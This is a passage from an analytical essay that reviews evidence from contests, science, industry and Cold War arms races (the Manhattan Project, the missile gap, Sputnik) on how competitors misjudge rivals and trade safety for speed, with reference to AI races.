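The crises were hypothetical, so nobody could say whether this confidence was excessive. Each man also rated only the policy he had chosen, so the link could arise because people who believe that force works choose force, even if they judge the enemy correctly.

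### From students to firms and states

The explanation based on unequal information should apply well to firms and states, which usually know far more about their own work than about a rival's secret projects. Reference-group neglect plausibly applies to firms too, since they also choose which markets to enter. In a survey of 2,994 entrepreneurs, 81% put their own chance of success at 70% or more, and a third were certain of success. Only 39% thought a business like theirs had at least a 70% chance.

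*Risk taking and effort provision in tournaments* (Jacober and Santos-Pinto, 2025) cites studies that found overconfidence in chief executives, finance chiefs and fund managers. But a manager can be too optimistic about an investment without misjudging a competitor. *Fortune Favours the Bold* suggests that such biases grow stronger in groups, organisations and states, although its simulation doesn't test this.

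The size of the errors is much harder to transfer. Seven percentile points among chess players can't be converted into months of lead in a technology race. Firms and governments can also pay analysts to study their rivals, which should reduce errors if decision-makers listen. But a government may compete in only one or two races of a given kind, so it may have fewer chances to correct its errors than students in an experiment, who may get feedback after every quiz.

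Direct evidence on AI is missing. No survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked officials, AI staff or the public to estimate the gap between competing countries or laboratories and then checked their answers against a measured gap.

A survey that asked both sides the same question could detect errors even if nobody had measured the actual gap. If staff at each of two rival laboratories say on average that their own laboratory is three months ahead, the two estimates are six months apart, and at least one side must be wrong. If each side says it is three months behind, the estimates are just as far apart, but at least one side is underrating itself. Asking only which side is ahead would not show how large the disagreement is, and asking only one side would not reveal it at all.

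## Evidence from real tournaments, science and industry

Researchers can rarely control what professional athletes, scientists and firms know about their rivals, so most field studies compare people who faced different rivals or held different positions but had much the same information. These comparisons show how contestants respond to a strong rival or a visible deficit. Measuring the effect of ignorance requires comparing people who knew different amounts about similar rivals, which few field studies do.

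### Golfers facing Tiger Woods

In *Quitters Never Win* (2011), Jennifer Brown looked for the discouragement effect in professional golf. Tiger Woods was so dominant that his entry lowered the other players' chances of a large prize. He skipped some tournaments, so Brown could compare other golfers' scores with and without him.

Stronger golfers needed 0.8 more strokes per tournament when Tiger Woods played, while weaker golfers' scores appeared unaffected, according to the abstract of an early draft reprinted in The Sports Economist's *The Superstar Effect*. In *Tiger Woods' superstar status hobbled the competition* (2011), Brown estimates that Woods earned $54.5 million on the tour between 1999 and 2006, and would have earned $48.4 million if his presence had not worsened his rivals' play.

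However, Woods chose which tournaments to enter. If he preferred difficult courses, scores would be worse when he played even if nobody was discouraged. Goff, in *Tiger in the House*, criticised Brown's draft for not measuring course difficulty precisely enough. But Kellogg Insight reports that the effect disappeared when Woods was in a slump, which counts against this explanation because his form did not change how hard the courses were. Brown also found no sign that rivals took more risks or felt intimidated, and concluded that they tried less hard. The data measure scores, not effort, so this conclusion depends on ruling out other explanations.

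Other researchers doubt that the effect exists. Connolly and Rendleman (2008) had already studied how Woods affected other players, including those paired with him, and in 2014 they challenged Brown's evidence. Babington, Goerg and Kitchens (2020), in *Do Tournaments With Superstars Encourage or Discourage Competition?*, examined men's and women's professional golf and alpine skiing and found little robust evidence of a superstar effect. Their estimates were close to Brown's, but they couldn't rule out that a superstar's presence makes no difference.

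Guryan, Kroft and Notowidigdo (2009) used the tour's partly random pairings and found that golfers paired with Woods played no worse. This is weaker evidence against Brown, because everyone in the tournament competes with Woods for the prize, whether or not they are paired with him.

Golf therefore offers only uncertain support for the discouragement effect. Brown's comparison also can't show the effect of incomplete information, because it varies only whether Woods is playing, which golfers know.

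### Programmers facing more or stronger rivals

In *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments*, Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti (2015) studied 2,775 programmers who were randomly assigned to 755 contests, and so could not choose which to enter. Most did worse when they faced more competitors, but the most skilled did better. According to a summary by Innovation Growth Lab, the least skilled hardly responded, and the response became more negative as skill rose, until it turned upwards near the top.

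The all-pay contest with private values predicts this pattern, because adding many rivals in that model discourages middling players but makes the strongest try harder. An average over all contestants would hide the increase in effort among the strongest.

*Motives, Gender, and Experience* (2025) examined how 1,677 programmers responded to stronger rivals in 38 matches on Topcoder, a platform that sorts programmers into divisions by skill. Programmers just above and just below the dividing line were about equally able, but those just above it faced much stronger opponents and performed worse. This comparison isolates the effect of rivals only if nothing else that affects performance, such as the difficulty of the problems, changes at the line.

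Both studies vary the rivals but not what programmers know about them. In another programming experiment that Innovation Growth Lab describes, contestants could look up detailed profiles of the others in their group of 20 once the contest began. If programmers in these two studies could do the same, those who slackened may have done so because they could see whom they faced, but neither study has a group without that information to compare them with.

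### What a public leaderboard changes

The online platform Kaggle runs contests to make the most accurate predictions from a dataset. A public leaderboard shows every team's scores as they arrive. *Dynamic Tournament Design* (Lemus and Marshall, 2020) analysed 57 of these contests, which averaged 894 teams and a prize of about $30,000.

Teams were more likely to quit when they fell behind. For each standard deviation by which a team trailed the leader, its latest submission was 2.8 percentage points more likely to be its last. When somebody sharply raised the top score, teams that went on to finish in the top ten sent about 5% more submissions, while the others sent about 4% fewer.

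This resembles the split among programmers, but Lemus and Marshall sorted the teams by their final results. Teams that keep working tend to finish higher, so the sorting may produce part of the pattern.

All of these contests had a leaderboard, so the data can't directly show what happens without one. Lemus and Marshall estimated the cost of making a submission and the spread of scores, then calculated how teams would behave if each saw only its own scores. In their calculations, hiding the leaderboard reduced submissions by about a fifth and the best score by 1.7%.

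The loss came from the strongest teams. A team that can't see its rivals' scores stops once its own is high enough that further work seems unprofitable. With a leaderboard, it may see that another team has already beaten that score, and continue. The leaderboard increased submissions most where each submission was costly compared with the prize, and where strong teams' scores varied widely, so the lead often changed hands. In about 20% of the contests, however, the leaderboard lowered the predicted best score.

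The model assumes that teams know each other's abilities throughout, so these results concern hidden progress rather than hidden ability. They also differ from the results for races in which any visible lead makes the follower quit, because on Kaggle one lucky submission can put a follower in front.

Lemus and Marshall also ran an experiment. They randomly divided 220 students into 44 contests of five, each with a $50 gift card as the prize, and displayed a leaderboard in half of the contests. Contests with a leaderboard received 39.5 submissions on average, compared with 7.8 in the others. The best score was also higher, by 30% of the average best score.

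Random assignment shows that the leaderboard caused the difference, but not which part of its information did. Students without a leaderboard received no feedback, so they didn't know their own scores either. Someone who won't see a score has little reason to submit again. This may explain why submissions rose fivefold in the experiment but much less in the model, where teams always see their own scores. A third group of students who saw only their own scores would have separated the effect of learning about rivals from that of learning about oneself.

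In *Performance feedback in competitive product development*, Gross (2017) studied 4,294 commercial logo design contests. Feedback reduced participation but improved later designs, so it could either raise or lower the number of very good ones. Gross estimated designers' costs and simulated different feedback policies, which suggested that feedback produces more high-quality designs overall. But feedback in these contests tells designers both what the client likes and how they compare with their rivals. The improvement may come entirely from learning what the client likes, in which case telling designers only where they rank would not produce it.

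### Weightlifters who can see their rank

Position may also affect how much risk people take. Risk-taking is hard to measure because researchers usually see only results, but weightlifters must announce each weight before they attempt it. This allowed Genakos and Pagliero (2012) to measure how ambitious an attempt was separately from whether it succeeded in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*.

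Weightlifters just behind the leaders took the greatest risks. An earlier draft, *Risk taking and performance in multistage tournaments*, reports that risk-taking rises from first place to sixth, then falls towards the bottom of the ranking. Lifters also performed worse than expected when near the top.

This makes more sense if lifters take risks when a success could win them a medal, and stop when even a very good lift would leave them too far back. A theory in which people gamble more the further they fall behind would not predict it. In the laboratory AI race, the gap between two players was usually small, so researchers would have had little chance to see players stop taking risks when they were far behind.

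The weightlifters in Genakos and Pagliero's study always knew their rank, and only the rank itself varied. The researchers describe their result as showing what happens when competitors learn their relative performance. But without competitions that hid the rankings for comparison, the study can't show whether lifters would take fewer risks overall if they didn't know where they stood.

### Scientists racing for the same protein

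In science, the first team to publish a discovery gets most of the credit, and a team that hurries may do worse work. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) tests whether competition has this effect in structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Scientists deposit their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which calculates or checks several measures of quality, so they can't make a rushed structure look better than it is.

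Teams in this field don't see each other's progress. In Hill and Stein's model, a scientist doesn't know whether or when a rival has started on the same protein. The scientist knows only how attractive the project is, and therefore how likely others are to want it. Spending longer on the project improves the work but gives a possible rival more time to publish first. The model resembles Hopenhayn and Squintani's secret race to file a patent, except that in Hill and Stein's version the chance of having a rival depends on the project's value.

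Hill and Stein predicted how often other scientists would cite a protein structure, using facts known before it was solved, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it. They call this prediction the project's potential. They counted two teams as racing if the loser had already deposited its structure when the winner's became public.

About 6% of low-potential structures (10th percentile) were in a race, and the rate was 3.8 percentage points higher for high-potential structures (90th percentile). The table, calculated from Hill and Stein's estimates, shows how the two groups differed in speed and quality.

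| Comparison of high- with low-potential structures | Months faster | Quality lower by (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| All structures | 2.4 | 0.67 |
| Adjusted for the size of the structure | 2.3 | 0.61 |
| Same lead scientist | 1.5 | 0.49 |
| Same lead scientist, adjusted for size | 1.3 | 0.45 |

The evidence on quality is stronger than the evidence on speed. When Hill and Stein compared structures by the same lead scientist, the difference in speed was no longer statistically significant. They also measured time only from when a team collected its X-ray data, which leaves out growing the crystals, a step that can take the longest.

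Structures of important proteins might be lower in quality only because those proteins are harder to solve. To check this, Hill and Stein used a comparison group of federally funded structural-genomics teams, whose job is to deposit a wide variety of structures. These teams have less reason to care about being first, because only about 20% of their structures ever appear in a journal, compared with more than 80% of other teams' structures. If difficulty were the whole explanation, quality should fall with potential just as steeply in both groups. It fell more steeply among the other teams, as one would expect if competition causes rushing.

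This comparison assumes that the difference in difficulty between important and unimportant proteins is the same for both groups. The scientists being compared also differ in how much they care about winning, but they work under the same secrecy.

Hill and Stein came closer to varying information in a survey experiment that randomly changed how competitive a project appeared to researchers from several fields. Researchers who believed that a project was very competitive said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks. Because the experiment changed beliefs about rivals while keeping the project the same, it is the most direct field evidence that expecting a rival leads people to cut corners, although the researchers only reported what they would do.

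Scientists may also expect more competition than there is. iSchools reports that 877 structural biologists surveyed by Hill and Stein overestimated both the chance of losing a race and how much losing would hurt them. On average, they put the chance at 27%. In the main data from *Race to the Bottom*, about 8% of new structures from teams outside structural genomics were in a race, although this figure omits races that one side abandoned before depositing anything. Losing teams did receive 21% fewer citations and were less likely to publish in a top journal, according to Hill and Stein's *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025).

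If scientists' fear of rivals is exaggerated, telling them how rare races are might slow them down and improve their work. Telling each team whether it had a rival would be riskier, since it would reassure most teams but probably make the few in a race hurry more. No study here tested either policy.

Later teams made up for most of the lost quality by solving the same structures again, at about $120,000 each. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971, or between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion under a wider range of assumptions. Because the damage could be repaired, unlike a disaster in the earlier safety models, scientists may have been more willing to cut corners here than they would be if a mistake could ruin them too.

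### Disk drives and drugs

Harris and Vickers predicted that when firms can see each other's positions in a race, the leader works harder than the follower. Lerner (1997), in *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, found the reverse among makers of computer disk drives. Firms that trailed the leader innovated more. Lerner controlled for technological opportunities, firms' access to finance, and firms entering and leaving the industry. The pattern was weaker where rivalry should matter less, for example among firms that made drives for their own computers, which supports the idea that firms were responding to each other.

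But there are other explanations. A firm that has just taken the lead by finishing a new product may need time before the next one, whatever its rivals do. Igami (2013) studied the same industry between 1981 and 1998 and found that established firms held back because a new drive would take sales from their old ones. This effect explained at least 51% of the delay between new entrants' innovations and those of established firms. A leader with a profitable product has more to lose this way than a follower.

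Lerner's study compares firms by their position, but it doesn't separate those that knew about their rivals' next products from those that didn't. Rivals could see a disk drive once it was on sale, but not while it was still in development.

Races seem even more likely among drug companies, since a patent can bring the winner large profits. Cockburn and Henderson (1994), in *Racing To Invest?*, used internal data on individual research programmes from ten major pharmaceutical firms. If firms were racing, their spending on the same kind of drug should move together. Cockburn and Henderson found only a weak link between rivals' investments after allowing for scientific opportunities, which lead several firms to spend more at the same time even if none is watching the others.

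A weak link between rivals' spending doesn't rule out racing. In theory, some firms speed up when a rival invests more and others give up, so their responses could cancel out in the average. The firms may also not have known what their rivals were spending. Years later, researchers can compare companies' internal spending figures, but at the time a firm could respond only to what it knew of its rival's programme.

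## Historical arms and technology races

Declassified records of past arms races show mistaken beliefs about rivals more clearly than the effects of those beliefs, because a government at war or preparing for one usually has several reasons to hurry.

### A race against a rival that had dropped out

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that a new type of bomb might be possible and that Germany had already begun research. According to *The Principal Uncertainty* (Houghton, 2013), American scientists agreed by mid-1942 that Germany was ahead, though their estimates of its lead ranged from six months to three years. Their belief was reasonable, because German chemists had discovered nuclear fission and a physicist who had left Berlin in 1940 reported that almost every German expert on the subject was visiting the same institute.

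In June 1942, the leaders of Germany's nuclear project decided that separating uranium isotopes was too difficult in wartime and turned to reactors instead. Werner Heisenberg later estimated that Germany spent about 5 million marks on nuclear research during the war, compared with 200 to 300 million on rockets. The United States set up the Manhattan Project in August 1942, just after Germany, the rival it feared, had given up serious work on a bomb.

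The belief that Germany was ahead seems to have produced a sprint only once the US was at war and its leaders thought a bomb was feasible. More than two years after Einstein's letter, the US government had spent only about $300,000 on fission research. In 1941 a British report concluded that a bomb could be ready in time to affect the war. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes the report as both an encouragement and a reminder of Germany's head start. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons in 1939–40, but had narrowed enough by 1942 for the US to forecast when it would have a bomb.

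The mistake lasted partly because officials assumed the worst when they lacked evidence. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, they assumed that Germany's best scientists had the support of all of German industry unless they had definite knowledge to the contrary. The Manhattan Project was also so secret that military intelligence officers knew too little about atomic energy to judge German progress.

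British intelligence may have had better information than Washington about Germany's nuclear work. Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018), a popular account, claims that by mid-1942 Britain knew that Germany was sending heavy water, a material for reactors, to only two small users, and did not tell Washington. But better information might not have stopped the American project. Wellerstein (2016), in *Historical thoughts on Michael Frayn's Copenhagen*, thinks that if Heisenberg had told the Danish physicist Niels Bohr in 1941 that Germany wasn't building a bomb, few people would have believed it without proof.

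German scientists made the opposite mistake, fearing an Allied bomb less than the Allies feared a German one. Wellerstein lists this among the reasons they failed to build a bomb. When the Allies told a group of captured German physicists about Hiroshima, Heisenberg suggested that some American amateur was bluffing, according to a transcript in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project* (2013).

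### Why work continued after 1944

In November 1944, eight months before the first American atomic test, a US intelligence team found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany had no atomic bomb and was far behind even on reactors. The US Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* reports that Samuel Goudsmit, the team's chief scientist, called the evidence irrefutable.

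For those eight months, the United States had no serious competitor for the bomb itself. Houghton notes that US intelligence had dismissed Japan as an atomic threat because it seemed to lack the uranium, the industry and enough physicists.

Roosevelt and Churchill were already considering Japan as a target in September 1944, two months before the Strasbourg discovery, according to a note in Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944). The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb* quotes Wellerstein's view that the bomb's purpose shifted gradually from deterring Germany to striking Japan first.

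The Manhattan Project's best-known safety question was whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Edward Teller, one of the project's physicists, feared that it might and, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, urged the government to delay while scientists did more calculations and tests. The team showed that this was very unlikely, but some worry remained until the first test, in July 1945. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the preference for speed partly to uncertainty about Germany. That may be true of earlier decisions, but by July 1945 Germany had surrendered, and the US had known for eight months that it had no bomb. The war with Japan better explains the hurry at that stage.

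Emery-Xu and colleagues also quote Einstein as telling Roosevelt in a letter that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known Germany would fail to build one. The quotation comes from a 1947 issue of Newsweek, two years after Roosevelt's death, so it reflects Einstein's later feelings, not what he told the president.

### The missile gap

In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which can carry nuclear warheads from one continent to another. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this belief by saying his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. Emery-Xu and colleagues date the remark to October 1957, when US intelligence had detected only three launches of rockets that large. They argue that Soviet leaders hoped the United States would give up the race if it thought it was far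 behind.

US intelligence agencies reported their joint view of Soviet strength in a series of estimates. CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957) estimated that the Soviets could have 10 missiles ready between mid-1958 and mid-1959, and 500 two or three years later. These figures described what Soviet industry could do and were not a forecast. CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (1960) contained forecasts, and every agency involved thought the Soviets were unlikely to have more than 200 missiles on launchers by mid-1961. Six months later the agencies disagreed so much that CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* set out three possible Soviet programmes. A CIA briefing in May 1961 lowered the figures, and CIA's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) lowered them much further that September.

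| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBMs around mid-1961 | Mid-1963 | US Air Force's view of mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | 500 possible | – | – |
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 350–450 | 640 |
| August 1960 | – | 200, 400 or 700 | 700 |
| May 1961 | 50–100 | – | – |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 | 250 |

Some of these figures count missiles on launchers and others count launchers, but the difference is too small to explain the fall. Even the lowest forecast for mid-1961 in the February 1960 estimate was more than five times the highest joint figure in September 1961.

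The August 1960 estimate shows how the error arose. Analysts had not positively identified any operational launch site outside the test range. They judged the direct evidence insufficient and relied partly on what they thought Soviet planners would want. The Army's intelligence chief objected that much of the evidence was negative, and that dismissing it as insufficient led to overestimates. He was right. According to the September 1961 estimate, the Soviets had probably decided in about 1958 to build only a few of their first, cumbersome missiles while they developed a better one.

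Emery-Xu and colleagues write that in 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) gives the same count, quoting Daniel Ellsberg, a former US defence analyst, and attributes the Soviet figure to the 1961 intelligence estimate. But the partly declassified text of that estimate gives a range of 10 to 25 Soviet launchers, while allowing that there might have been only "a few". Four may be closer to the truth, but the agencies' range implied a US lead of 1.6 to 1 up to 4 to 1, rather than 10 to 1. The Air Force still believed that the Soviets had about 50, which would have put the United States behind.

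### What the United States built before and after the correction

The United States went from about 40 ICBMs in 1961 to more than 1,000 by 1965, so it deployed over 95% of that force after learning that it had overestimated Soviet missile strength. If the overestimate had driven the build-up, we would expect deployment to have slowed at that point.

Some of this followed from earlier plans, since the February 1960 estimate already refers to a large number of US launch sites planned for after 1961. The United States may also have feared that the Soviets would catch up. But according to the September 1961 estimate, the Soviets would have at most 125 launchers by mid-1963 and could then add 100 or possibly 150 a year. Even at the highest rate, that would give them about 425 by mid-1965. A later estimate published by the Office of the Historian put the likely number at 250 to 350. Mistaken beliefs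 probably helped to start the build-up, but they can't explain why it went so far.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argues that the rapid American missile build-up was unnecessary and hastened the time when a president would have only minutes to respond to a warning of attack. The analysts of February 1960 had expected more US launch sites to increase the number of missiles the Soviets needed. By October 1972, the Soviet Union had 1,527 ICBM launchers, according to CIA's *Soviet Forces for Intercontinental Attack* (1972). The US build-up could therefore have made the feared Soviet force more likely, although US analysts thought Soviet leaders had wanted several hundred missiles anyway.

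This danger came from having the missiles, whereas the earlier safety models are about carelessness in developing a technology. The clearest example of such carelessness came in October 1960, when a prototype of the new Soviet missile exploded on its launch pad and killed dozens of people because engineers under pressure to launch had tried to repair it while it was full of fuel. Soviet leaders knew how few missiles they had, so this haste did not come from overrating their position.

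### Sputnik

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. Ryan and Keeley, in *Sputnik and US Intelligence*, write that the shock to the American public reshaped the country's priorities in the following decade. President Eisenhower, who had not treated the US satellite programme, Vanguard, as urgent, now gave it higher priority. A Vanguard launch failed in December, and a separate Army rocket launched the first American satellite at the end of January 1958.

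Emery-Xu and colleagues use the early space race as an example of public information showing that two rivals are close. The Soviet Union and the United States launched their first satellites less than four months apart, but Soviet rockets were much more powerful. The second Soviet satellite, launched in November 1957, weighed 1,120 pounds, while the first American one weighed about 31.

According to the December 1957 estimate, the Sputnik satellites had probably been launched with the same main rocket stages as the Soviet ICBM. The launches were therefore good evidence that the Soviets could build a powerful rocket, but not direct evidence of how many they would build. This accurate public demonstration of what Soviet rockets could do may have made exaggerated beliefs about the number of missiles easier to accept.

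The United States certainly moved faster after Sputnik, but its response is a weak test of whether rivals sacrifice safety, because when an uncrewed satellite launch fails, the country that attempted it bears most of the loss.

### South Africa's hidden weapons

South Africa kept its nuclear weapons programme secret. Emery-Xu and colleagues write that it began in 1971, assembled its first weapon in 1979, built five more by 1990 and then dismantled them all. They mistakenly call the first weapon thermonuclear. South Africa's weapons were fission bombs of the simplest type, which fire one piece of enriched uranium into another.

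South Africa's nuclear weapons programme would probably not have started a race even if it had been public. The two superpowers already had thousands of nuclear weapons and no reason to race, while South Africa's neighbours lacked the means to compete. Emery-Xu and colleagues instead argue that secrecy prevented a race, because South Africa's rivals didn't know how far behind they were. But the secret was incomplete, since the United States was suspicious enough to stop exporting nuclear fuel to South Africa. Secrecy more plausibly protected the programme from sanctions or attack. Their account also gives no evidence about how carefully South African engineers worked.

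### Sorting the cases by gap and information

Emery-Xu and colleagues sort four cases in a table by the gap between the rivals and by what the rivals knew. Each entry gives the risk that the trailing side took.

| Information | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Private | Low: South African nuclear programme | High: ICBM race |
| Public | High: space race | Low: Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty |

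The pattern matches their model, in which the danger comes from weak states when information is private and from closely matched states when it is public. They use the treaty to illustrate a gap so wide and visible that competing is pointless. Most states without nuclear weapons accept inspections in return for help with peaceful technology.

However, the table mixes beliefs with facts. The gap in the ICBM race is large only if we use the American belief that the Soviets were far ahead. By 1961 the United States was actually ahead, and the Soviets had chosen to build few missiles. South Africa's gap was large whether we compare it with the superpowers, which were very far ahead of it, or with its neighbours, which were far behind.

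"Risk" also means different things in different entries: the number of missiles in one, the urgency of a satellite programme in another, and the decision to seek nuclear weapons at all in the other two. None of these meanings covers how many precautions a state gave up to go faster.

The four cases are too few and too closely connected to test the model. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to illustrate it, and the two high-risk entries involve the same countries, years and Soviet rocket. The Manhattan Project, which they discuss at length, is missing and would be hard to place because the United States thought it was behind when it was ahead. The treaty entry also fits other explanations, since states may stay out of a nuclear race because they fear retaliation or want the technology on offer. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute North Korea's decision to compete to its high enmity.

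A case outside the table provides better evidence about safety. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet biological weapons laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. Emery-Xu and colleagues, who give the date as 1982 and the toll as more than 100, report that Soviet biologists said they had favoured speed over safety partly because the United States might catch up. Yet the United States had announced in 1969 that it was giving up biological weapons. If the biologists' explanation is sincere, they were compromising safety to stay ahead of a rival that had publicly stopped, as we might expect when one side doesn't trust the other's promise.

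### Errors in both directions

US intelligence sometimes underrated its rivals. Houghton writes that after 1945, American experts agreed that the Soviet Union was unlikely to have an atomic bomb before 1953, but it tested one in 1949. The agencies then overestimated Soviet missiles several times in a row. They had much the same people and the same lack of evidence each time, so this is closer to one long error than to several separate ones. Overrating Germany and Soviet missiles while underrating the Soviet bomb does not show a consistent bias.

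The two kinds of error differed in how hard they were to correct. Fear of a German bomb led the US government to give the head of the Manhattan Project, General Leslie Groves, unusual power over atomic intelligence, and his organisation eventually discovered that the fear was unfounded. After the war, American leaders thought they had years to spare, so they let that organisation break up and were slow to rebuild it. Houghton describes a vicious circle in which poor intelligence made the Soviet programme look distant, which removed the urgency to improve the intelligence.
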